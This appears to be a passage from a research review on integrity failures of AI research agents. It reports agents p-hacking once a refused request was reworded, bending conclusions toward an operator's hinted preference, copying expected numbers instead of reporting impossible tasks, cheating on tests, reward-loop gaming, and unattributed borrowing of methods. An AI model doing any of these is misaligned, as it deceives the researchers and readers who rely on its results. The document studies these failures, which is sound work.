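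Cunningham collected 651 of the papers, which he described as "fully automated with no human guidance" in an introduction quoted by Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He asked whether the agents had p-hacked, or adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. Economists often test for this with t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A result usually counts as significant when its t-statistic is above about 2, so p-hacking produces too many results just above that threshold. Cunningham found such a cluster and reported evidence of p-hacking. His measure of bunching was 1.52, where 1 would mean no bunching.

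Three days later Cunningham withdrew the claim, after a reader's question led him to discover that rounding had produced the cluster. He had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers printed in the papers' tables. If a table gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the calculated t-statistic is exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be as low as 1 or as high as 5. Many small estimates round to the same simple ratio, so they pile up at 2 even without manipulation. When he removed the values of exactly 2, his measure fell from 1.52 to 1.02.

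The corrected result is modest evidence in the agents' favour, since it makes it unlikely that they routinely adjusted their analyses until the results were just significant. But an agent could still choose among several analyses that all give highly significant results, or abandon a question when the first results are disappointing, and neither would cause bunching at 2.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gives a small demonstration of how a false finding can arise in an ordinary conversation. He gave Claude 100 rows of random numbers to analyse. Claude made about 25 comparisons and reported a promising result with a p-value of 0.019. It applied the standard correction for multiple comparisons only after Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests gave 0.475, and Claude concluded that there was nothing there.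 An agent running unattended won't be asked that question unless a developer builds it in.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they could detect different problems. The agent that picks the best of ten test scores would pass Chen and colleagues' checks, because its code does produce the reported 72.2%. The overstated negative conclusion about detectors would also pass, because the six failed attempts were real. FARS's excellent record shows that its papers match its code, but it could still be selecting lucky results. Cunningham's test could not have detected a number typed directly into the code. No system has been through all of these tests, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

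The selection step probably has the largest effect on how agents distort their results. AI Scientist v2 tends to select experiments with high test scores, and the scores it reports are too high. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied got feedback mainly from AI reviewers, which repeatedly rejected their drafts and objected to unsupported claims. These agents wrote cautious negative papers. In both cases, the results were distorted in the direction the feedback favored. However, the two cases involve different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish that the feedback was the cause.

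Whether agents make things up also depends on the task. On the shape puzzle, an agent could easily generate its own data, and several did. MLR-Agent had to program ambitious experiments from scratch, while APE's agents analyse existing public data with familiar statistical methods and can change the subject if they get stuck. Agents seem most likely to make something up when they would otherwise have nothing to hand in.

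Newer systems may also be better. The only 2026 system that Chen and colleagues examined had by far the lowest fabrication rate, and Kirgis and colleagues used newer models than Luo and colleagues did. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 AI Scientist did much better than the 2025 MLR-Agent. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

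Developers have begun to build restraints into the research process, which makes it harder to tell how a model would behave without them. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes a system the economist built in August 2026, in which Claude turns a one-line topic into a full paper. The system writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it sees the results, and it blocks any paper containing a number it can't trace to a source. One of its papers, from October, is about whether new data centres raise local electricity prices. It reports no detectable change in residential prices and rules out effects below roughly −5% or above +4.5%. The weak null results lacked such a range. Nobody has verified the paper, so it shows a more careful way to report a null result but is not yet evidence that the result is right.

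## Does pressure or reward for results change what agents do?

An experimenter can separate a model's habits from the effects of pressure by keeping the agent and data the same and changing the instructions or the reward. New instructions take minutes to write, and several groups tried this in 2026. Changing the reward requires retraining the agent, which is slow and expensive, so some of the clearest results on rewards come from much simpler agents of the 1990s.

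### A request that agents refused until it was reworded

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.2), the data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. The researchers ran 640 sessions using eight versions of the instructions, an average of ten sessions for each combination of study, agent and version.

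*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for testing whether agents p-hack, reports that both agents refused when openly asked for a significant result and called the request misconduct. Both complied when Asher and colleagues presented the same request as a careful way to describe uncertainty. The agents then wrote programs that tried many combinations of analytical choices, such as how much data to include around a cut-off, and ranked the results by significance. Because the top estimate in such a list is selected for its significance, its p-value is meaningless as a test of one planned analysis.

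Whether the agents refused to p-hack depended on how the request was worded. This is a bad sign for output counts, because an instruction to deliver ten findings sounds like an ordinary target and creates pressure to p-hack only when the honest findings run out. Asher and colleagues did not ask for a number of findings, but an agent that fails to recognise a reworded request for p-hacking would probably also fail to recognise the pressure from a target.

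The package includes an artificial dataset to illustrate such a search. The treatment has no effect, and there are 25,920 defensible ways to analyse the data. Of these, 1,268 (just under 5%) give a significant result, as expected by chance. The most significant has a p-value of 0.001, which would normally be strong evidence. But when the package repeated the whole search on 200 datasets with no effect, 64% of the searches found a result at least that significant.

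An agent wouldn't have to try all 25,920. One of the package's search methods starts from the planned analysis, changes one choice at a time, and stops when a result is significant. On data with no effect, it found a significant result 64% of the time and needed about 25 analyses. A research agent could do that in minutes, and a paper that reported only the last analysis would look like any other paper.

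An agent can also respond honestly without refusing. An operator may have a good reason to want the highest defensible estimate, such as learning how bad a side effect could be. The package's documentation recommends that the agent calculate this estimate, label it as the maximum of a search, and list everything it tried, which makes the search useful to readers.

### Bending an analysis and bending its conclusion

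An agent under pressure for a positive result can distort its analysis or its conclusion. In the weekend study, it could distort the analysis by scoring arithmetic in twenty ways and reporting only the one that showed a gain. Its claim about arithmetic would match its table, but the table would omit the other nineteen results. It could also leave the numbers unchanged and distort the conclusion by writing that deleting near-identical documents improves accuracy, although only one subject in four improved.

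A careful reader can catch a distorted conclusion by comparing it with the results table, but usually needs the run log to catch a distorted analysis.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured the two separately. They used the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each designed and carried out the whole analysis 20 times under neutral instructions and 20 more times under instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

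| Agent and instructions | Estimates significantly in favour | Runs concluding in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Under neutral instructions, both agents reached a favourable conclusion about as often as people did (8 of 72 human teams). The confirmatory instructions raised Claude Code's rate from 10% to 90%, but the change in its estimates could easily be due to chance. The instructions had little effect on Codex. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the instructions had almost no effect on either agent.

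A third set of instructions asked for no particular result but told the agents that they were social scientists who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. Favourable conclusions rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but both increases could be due to chance, and the average estimates stayed almost the same. The human teams with the most anti-immigration views had produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams. Telling an agent that it has a belief may not reproduce the effect of having one. But the comparison suggests that an agent needs a request, or something close to one, before its conclusions change much.

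Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what will count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Without a rule, an agent can decide what the evidence means after seeing it. Under confirmatory instructions, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Under neutral instructions, nine plans had no explicit rule, and only two of those runs ended in support.

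But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 confirmatory runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The larger change was in whether the agent used its rule, as the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two. Requiring a written plan therefore gives an operator little protection unless a separate program or person applies the rule to the results.

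One confirmatory run shows how this can happen. The agent introduced a new rule at the end and concluded that the hypothesis had support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the expected direction. But all 18 came from the same surveys, so their errors were correlated and they provided much weaker evidence than 18 independent estimates would have.

### Choosing from a stable set of results

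Claude Code's estimates barely changed under pressure, which shows that it generated much the same set of results. This doesn't show which results it put forward, because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the analyses in a run. Claude Code carried out about 53 analyses per run under neutral instructions, and 18.7% were significantly in favour, so a typical run already contained about ten results that the agent could present as support without producing new ones.

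*Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines how agents designed a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over time. The agents had to make choices such as which of four definitions of employment to use. Running each agent's code with the alternatives showed which option would have given the most significant result. Agents chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. They also favoured options that seemed sensible. The link between choices and significance is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the agents chose those options because of their significance.

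Even a modest preference for significant results distorts a literature. Suppose an agent can analyse its data in two equally reasonable ways, and in 10% of null datasets one way gives a significant result and the other does not. An agent that chooses at random would report these false positives in 5% of null datasets. An agent four times as likely to choose the significant result would report them in 8%. Either analysis would pass review, and the agent would have run only two.

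### When the operator hints at the answer

Operators often reveal what they hope to find, even though most don't ask for p-hacking. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested the effect of such hints on data with a known answer. They simulated the prices of 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had not affected three other departments, for an average effect of about 4.2%. The effect built up slowly, so a competent analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%.

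In one experiment, 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed data on hospital mergers and prices under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked the model to determine whether hospitals raised prices after merging. The second said that the user wanted to show that they did, and the third that the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models received each prompt 30 times. The experiment also used a second version of the data, relabelled as sales in shops, and produced 2,160 responses across both versions.

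The models that did best under neutral instructions generally gave higher estimates when the user wanted an effect and lower ones when the user wanted none. The drop was especially large for each company's leading model in the test (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.5). These shifts in reported estimates may be compatible with the results for Claude Code, because the two studies measured different things. Allen and Peterson recorded the figure each model presented as its answer, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything the agent had calculated. Both results would follow if the models calculated much the same things whatever the user wanted, but chose different ones to report.

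Allen and Peterson argue that reading "I want to show" as an instruction does not make the models' behavior helpful, because a helpful analyst may present a disappointing result gently but should not change the number. This is right for anyone who relies on the answer. The experiment is relevant to operators whose careers depend on a count, because they may put the same wish into every prompt without intending to cheat.

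Allen and Peterson also argue that accuracy and stability trade off, so that better models are easier to influence. The evidence for this is weaker, because of how they measure a model's response to the negative hint. For each department, they calculate

(neutral estimate − estimate under the hint) / neutral estimate,

and then average over all six departments. In the three departments without an effect, an accurate model has a neutral estimate close to zero, so the formula divides by a very small number. If its estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, its score is 50%. An inaccurate model whose estimate falls from 4% to 3.6% moves four times as far but scores only 10%. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look unstable. The changes in the overall estimates don't depend on this formula, so they are better evidence that hints work than that intelligence makes models more vulnerable to them.

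The models in this test are also several generations old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained in the newest models. The expired findings included six of the 11 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Newer models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but more inclined to praise whatever the user prefers. The effect of a hint about the desired result may therefore have grown or shrunk since Allen and Peterson measured it.

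### Answers to impossible tasks

Just seeing the expected result can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the data and code from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of these tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did so in all three runs of each.

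In another condition, the agents could also read the original paper. This raised Claude Code's overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5%, but on the impossible tasks its accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's fell to 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts at these tasks. An operator who counted completed reproductions could credit it with 11 false ones that it didn't produce without the paper.

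The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten impossible tasks. But copying the expected number is the error that a count of completed tasks would encourage most, because an honest report of failure adds nothing to the count. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes in prompt wording could nudge agents towards searching for an analysis that matched the published result.

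In every scenario of the benchmark SciIntegrity-Bench (Yang and colleagues, 2026), finishing the job conflicts with doing it honestly. Liu and colleagues report that 79 of its 231 runs (34.2%) ended in failure or flawed output. This figure doesn't separate incompetence from dishonesty. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so we shouldn't expect a third of ordinary research to go wrong in this way. To measure the effect of the pressure, researchers would need to give agents the same tasks with an easy and acceptable way to report that they could not finish.

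### Why a reward for each event leads to repetition

Training, unlike a prompt, also affects later runs. An old result in reinforcement learning is that an agent rewarded each time it does something useful may learn to undo and redo it repeatedly, if undoing it doesn't take away the reward.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by luck, so they gave it small rewards for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, earning rewards whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

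*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar failure in simulated football. Designers rewarded a player for touching the ball because possession is useful. The player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The reward simply counted touches, with the same credit for each one, however pointless.

Their paper also proves which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* must then be

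F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent that goes round in a circle gains potential on part of the lap and loses the same amount on the rest, so it earns nothing, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height. Ng and colleagues prove that extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best. For any other form, there is some task in which they do.

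Suppose the agent in the weekend study works in a loop. It runs the medicine comparison, writes it up, then clears its workspace and starts the same comparison again. The potential is 0 before the experiment, 2 after it and 5 once the paper is finished, and γ is 1. The table compares a designer who rewards only progress with one who also subtracts lost potential.

| Step | Reward for progress only | Change in potential |
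|---|---|---|
| Run the comparison | +2 | +2 |
| Write the paper | +3 | +3 |
| Clear the workspace and start again | 0 | −5 |
| Total for one lap | 5 | 0 |
| Total for ten laps | 50 | 0 |

There is still no profit when the rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the three potential-based rewards are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. The second is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so the total is 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0.

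The theorem protects a research agent less than the example suggests. It applies to extra rewards that a designer adds to a main reward, and guarantees only that they will not change how the agent pursues the main reward. If the main reward is one point per paper, the agent still earns a point each time it repeats the loop. Removing the gain from a loop also requires someone to recognise it as a loop. A program that describes the agent's situation by counting the papers in a folder will treat a second copy of the same paper as further progress.

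Repetition can also earn more points because it is faster. Suppose an agent takes three hours to write another copy of an existing result and 12 hours to complete a new study. In 36 hours, it can write 12 copies or three papers on new studies. With one point per paper, copying earns four times as much. If rejected copies earned nothing, a checker would have to reject more than three quarters of them before new studies earned more.

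A modern research agent may not go this far. The bicycle rider learned only from its rewards, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about why copying one's own papers is wrong, and its developers also train it to be honest. Developers would notice 12 identical papers and change the reward. If identical copies then stopped earning points, training would favour papers that use different titles, wording and subsets of the same data, which developers would be less likely to notice. The bicycle experiment shows that a reward can produce repetition without any human example to imitate, but it doesn't show how much repetition to expect from an agent that also has other habits.

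### Cheating on tests

Operators often judge coding agents by whether their programs pass a set of tests, and an agent can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem behind it. Even rare cheating can matter if an operator runs the agent many times and keeps the result with the best score. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs, and cheating always scores higher than honest work. An operator who keeps the best of 100 runs has a 63% chance of choosing one in which the agent cheated. Operators who select this way therefore need a much lower rate of cheating than those who use a single run.

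Seeing other agents get away with cheating may also affect what an agent does. Mawer (2026), a software engineer, reports in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* that 94% of agents in a Harvard preprint cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then placed a test hack in a code repository, marked it as approved, and ran Claude Code on the repository 200 times. Claude Code never removed the hack, but it never copied it either, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% in that setting.

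Mawer attributes the danger more to the rules for accepting work than to bad examples in the code. Both results fit this explanation, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and Mawer tested only one agent. If the explanation is right, an operator who accepts sliced papers may teach agents on a shared project to slice, even without training, as long as each agent can see how the others' work was rewarded. Agents get such lessons often when an operator rewards output count, because the operator then accepts everything that reaches the required form.

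### No experiment has varied the count

Asher and colleagues, Alizadeh and colleagues, and Allen and Peterson varied only a prompt. The reproduction study also varied what the agents could read. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent the same ambition throughout their shadow evaluations. Randløv and Alstrøm changed a reward, and their rider reached the goal once they corrected it, but the rider was not a research agent.

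None of these studies compared agents rewarded for the number of papers or findings with agents rewarded for something else. There is good evidence that wording can change the conclusions of at least some agents. The prediction that training research agents on output counts would lead them to split up and duplicate their work is based on theory and evidence from simpler agents.

A laboratory could run the missing experiment by training one group of models with a point for each finished paper and another with a fixed reward for each project, regardless of how many papers it produced. It would then give both groups the same new projects and the same neutral prompt. If slicing occurred in 10% of projects in the fixed-reward group and 30% in the per-paper group, about 60 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

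Those 60 projects should come from several trained models, because training is partly random and a single model might have picked up the habit by chance. Training several models for each reward accounts for most of the cost. The laboratory would also need a measure of slicing that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on reward hacking, determined from the code itself whether an agent had cheated. To classify how openly the agent reported what it had done, it used judges who did not know which condition had produced each answer. For slicing, the equivalent would be to trace each paper back to its experiments in the run log and count how many papers shared experiments without disclosing it.

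## Do agents repeat and split their findings?

Agents already repeat their own work and other people's, even when they aren't rewarded for the number of papers they write. Researchers have measured repeated ideas and rediscovered results fairly well. Splitting findings across papers is harder to observe, partly because most of the research agents tested so far write exactly one paper per run and so have no opportunity to do it.

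### Few distinct ideas

Si and colleagues (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. A program turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared it with every earlier idea on the same topic. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. Non-duplicates became rarer as the run went on, and their total eventually levelled off.

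Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, generated 500 ideas per topic with the same system and got 138 distinct ones. The topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about 62 of the last 3,500 ideas in the longer run were new, or one in 56. An operator who counted raw ideas would credit the longer run with eight times the output, although it produced only 45% more distinct ideas.

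The exact figures depend on the 0.8 threshold, and two ideas can share most of their vocabulary but differ in the detail that matters. Gupta and Pruthi also compared the titles of AI proposals with the titles of human papers on the same topics. The AI titles covered a narrower range, with an average spread 0.76 times that of the human titles, even though the system had already removed duplicates.

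Repetition also depends on how the operator sets up the search. *Nova* (2024) describes a system that plans new literature searches between rounds of generating ideas. The system produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same approach without planning, so 5% is not a fixed limit on what a model can generate.

More recently, Huan Liu, Miao Liu and colleagues (2026) measured overlap among an agent's results. Their agent proposed accounting figures that might predict stock returns and tested them on real data. Of its 280 proposals, 159 gave a statistically significant result in the expected direction. Only 38 of those were independent, meaning they still predicted returns when tested alongside other signals (a "horse race"). About six to nine passed every further check. An operator who paid for each significant signal would therefore pay for about four signals to get one independent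 one.

### Borrowed methods

An idea that is new to the agent may already have been published. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, mostly proposals, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Counting the cases where those authors could not be reached, the share was 36%.

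One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to measure how certain a language model is of its answers. Each step matched one in a published paper but had a different name. For example, the proposal called the paper's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. Si and colleagues had earlier shown this proposal to expert reviewers, who gave it an average score of 6, against 5.5 for the human proposal paired with it. The reviewers were judging novelty and feasibility and had not been told to search for a source.

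Software also missed the overlap, as the system's own plagiarism check discarded only about 1% of its proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given both the proposal and its source. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Recognising a copy is therefore easier than finding the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi submitted.

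Experts who expect plagiarism may overreport it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by at least two points. The 24% figure already accounts for this. A bigger weakness is that nobody checked human proposals with the same suspicion, so we can't tell from the study whether agents borrow more than people do. The models also date from 2024, and newer agents may search the literature better.

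### Open problems with published answers

Mathematics offers clearer cases, because problems are stated exactly and people can check whether someone has already solved them. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom's website collects them and marks each one as open or solved, but sometimes a problem is marked open only because nobody has told the site about a solution. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, but for which GPT-5 helped them find published solutions.

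An agent that doesn't find an earlier solution to a problem may report its own as a discovery. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, was a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Computer proof checkers cannot prevent such duplication because they only test whether a proof is valid.

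In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems marked as open, used AI to filter out weak answers, and had experts judge the rest. The experts could grade 200 answers.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 |
| Correct but mathematically meaningless | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
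| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The meaningless answers often solved a trivial reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. An operator would report 63 successes by counting correct answers, but five by counting new results. The team had first counted its solution to problem 935 as new too, but later reclassified it as an independent rediscovery. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of new solutions at four. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

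Volunteers keep a register of AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports 57 entries in which AI worked without significant human help and nobody has found comparable literature, and another 24 in which somebody found comparable literature later. On those figures, about 30% of the results that looked new when they appeared had a precedent. The true share may be higher, because searches can miss earlier work. For problem 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one could still exist.

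Despite rediscovery on this scale, AI agents can evidently make major new discoveries. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems that mathematicians cared about. A simple count gives such discoveries the same credit as repeats of old ones.

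The larger tallies have this weakness. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among papers that disclosed a substantive use of AI, it found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of them fully resolved. These labels come from the papers' own descriptions, so they include any rediscovery the authors missed. The survey also recorded problems paper by paper, so two papers that solved the same problem would presumably add two to the total.

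Scoring an agent by how many solutions it reports gives it no reason to search the literature. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution takes three hours, a thorough search takes two, and 30% of solutions turn out to be known. In 30 hours, an agent that never searches reports ten solutions, seven of them new. An agent that searches before each problem and skips the solved ones reports about five, all new. The agent that never searches gets twice the score and produces more new results, but somebody else has to work out which three were already known. If a search took ten minutes, searching first would produce more new results but still score lower.

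### Crowded topics and copied methods

Agents can also crowd into the same subjects without repeating any particular paper. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) examines whether agents do better on subjects that economists have already written a lot about. It covers 981 AI papers and 41 human ones from Project APE, whose agents write economics papers that a Google model then judges in contests.

To measure this, Zampa converted the abstracts of these papers, along with those of about 1.67 million other economics publications, into embeddings. Each paper's density score is the average, over its 100 nearest neighbours, of

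exp((*s* − 1)/τ),

where *s* is the similarity between the paper and a neighbour, and τ controls how quickly the weight drops as similarity falls. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 contributes only 0.05. A high score therefore means that many publications are very close to the paper.

Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in density was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a 45-point gain raises the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. Among human papers, the difference was 11 points and was not statistically significant.

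The papers in crowded areas may be no better than the others, and the automated judge may just give familiar work higher ratings. Zampa replies that such a judge should also rate human papers in crowded areas higher, and the data show no such pattern. This reply is weak because there are only 41 human papers. Their confidence interval runs from −34 to 56 points, so the judge could favour familiar human papers just as strongly. The difference between the two groups was significant on the contest's more cautious rating but not on Elo, and Zampa calls the evidence suggestive.

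If an operator selects papers with a judge like this, the selected papers will come disproportionately from crowded areas, whether the agents write better papers on familiar subjects or the judge merely thinks so. An agent working in a crowded area is presumably more likely to repeat a finding, although Zampa did not measure duplication.

Agents also copy one another's methods. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and six questions about how the market had changed. Each agent wrote a report alone, revised it after two AI reviewers criticised it, and revised it again after reading the five reports the AI reviewers rated highest.

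The written criticism led many agents to change their analyses, but their estimates remained about as far apart as before. Reading the top reports shrank the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) by 80% to 99% within groups of agents that converged on the same measure.

The question about trading volume shows how little judgement this involved. At first, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it fell almost 5%. Both were right, because the price of a share had roughly doubled. Two of the top five reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 dollar agents switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 share agents switched to dollars. Estimates within each group became almost identical, but the spread across all 150 agents was the same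 as at the start. Gao and Xiao call this "imitation without understanding". On two other questions the overall spread grew, partly because agents adopted a method from the top reports inconsistently.

Gao and Xiao asked all the agents the same questions, so similar answers are not misconduct. But it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations, as it would be with the five reports of a single study. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality here, since the AI reviewers who chose the top reports may all have preferred certain methods. Answers are likely to be more alike when operators let agents read a common archive of successful papers. In a trial run, agents could read one another's files, so Gao and Xiao had to isolate them for the main experiment.

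### One result, four papers

The nearest demonstration of one finding becoming many outputs comes from finance. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) began with 31,460 accounting figures and combinations of figures that might predict stock returns, and used statistical tests to reduce these to 96 signals. For each signal, conventional software produced a report with all the results, and a language model then wrote three complete papers around that report, for a total of 288 papers. The three papers on each signal had the same evidence but different introductions, each with its own theory of why the signal should predict returns.

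In the 2026 journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, 95 signals passed the tests. The model now wrote four papers for each, 380 in total, in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. One paper in each set explained the signal by the slow spread of information among investors. Another used companies' production decisions and a third used households' consumption, according to a summary of Novy-Marx and Velikov's published code. The model could choose any theory for the fourth.

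An output count would record 380 papers where there are 95 statistical findings. It would also not show that the model wrote the theories after the results were available, although each paper presents its theory as a hypothesis that the data went on to support. Researchers call this HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known, and the working paper lists the generated papers under the author name "I. M. Harking". A reader who came across only one of the four papers on a finding would think that its theory had passed a test, and would have to see the others to notice that the same numbers were used to support all four theories.

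The extra papers can also raise citation counts. Each of the 288 papers in the first version cited Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four. Novy-Marx and Velikov calculated that they would gain at least 864 and 1,152 citations, respectively, if a citation index treated every version as a separate paper.

Novy-Marx and Velikov ordered several papers per signal to show how easily somebody could abuse the technology, so their result is not evidence that agents slice by choice. The papers are also closer to disguised duplicates than to slices, because each contains the whole finding with a different story around it, whereas slicing gives each paper a different part of the findings. But they show that a language model can turn one result into several presentable papers in minutes. The earlier calculation, in which making writing free raised the most profitable number of papers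 per project from two to five, assumed this ability.

### How to measure slicing

None of these studies counted how often an agent that is free to choose divides one piece of research into several papers. Methods that detect duplicates by looking for matching numbers or similar text would not work here, because the divided papers report different results from the same experiment and an agent can word each one differently.

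Suppose the weekend study takes 40 hours to train its two models, one with the deletion and one without, and then one hour per subject to test both. Four papers, one per subject, would share no accuracy figures, but 40 of the 41 computing hours behind each one (98%) would be the same. This overlap is visible in the run log but may not be visible in the papers.

Overlap alone is not proof of slicing, since the same two models could also support a legitimate separate paper on how much energy the smaller dataset saves. A fair test therefore needs some projects that deserve one paper and some that deserve several. It could work like this:

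1. Specialists examine a set of finished projects and agree on how many papers each one justifies.
2. An agent receives the data, code and run log of each project, and writes as many or as few papers as it likes.
3. A program traces every reported number to the computing behind it and finds pairs of papers with a high overlap.
4. Specialists who do not know the agent's instructions read those pairs. They judge whether one paper would have been enough, and whether each paper discloses the other.

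The main result would be how many more papers the agent writes than the specialists had agreed on. An agent that writes three papers for every project, including those that deserve three, is following a fixed habit rather than responding to the research. Experimenters could then repeat the test, changing only the instructions, to find out whether the agent splits its findings only when asked to.

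Studying existing archives would be an easier way to start. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, or just under two per family. Mathematicians could randomly select 100 of the families with more than one manuscript and judge whether a single paper would have served readers as well in each case. If they said yes for 20 of them, the true share would probably be between 12% and 28%. This would estimate the rate of slicing but not identify its cause, since OpenAI has not said whether the number of manuscripts affected any reward.

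## What happens when scientists who are counted use AI

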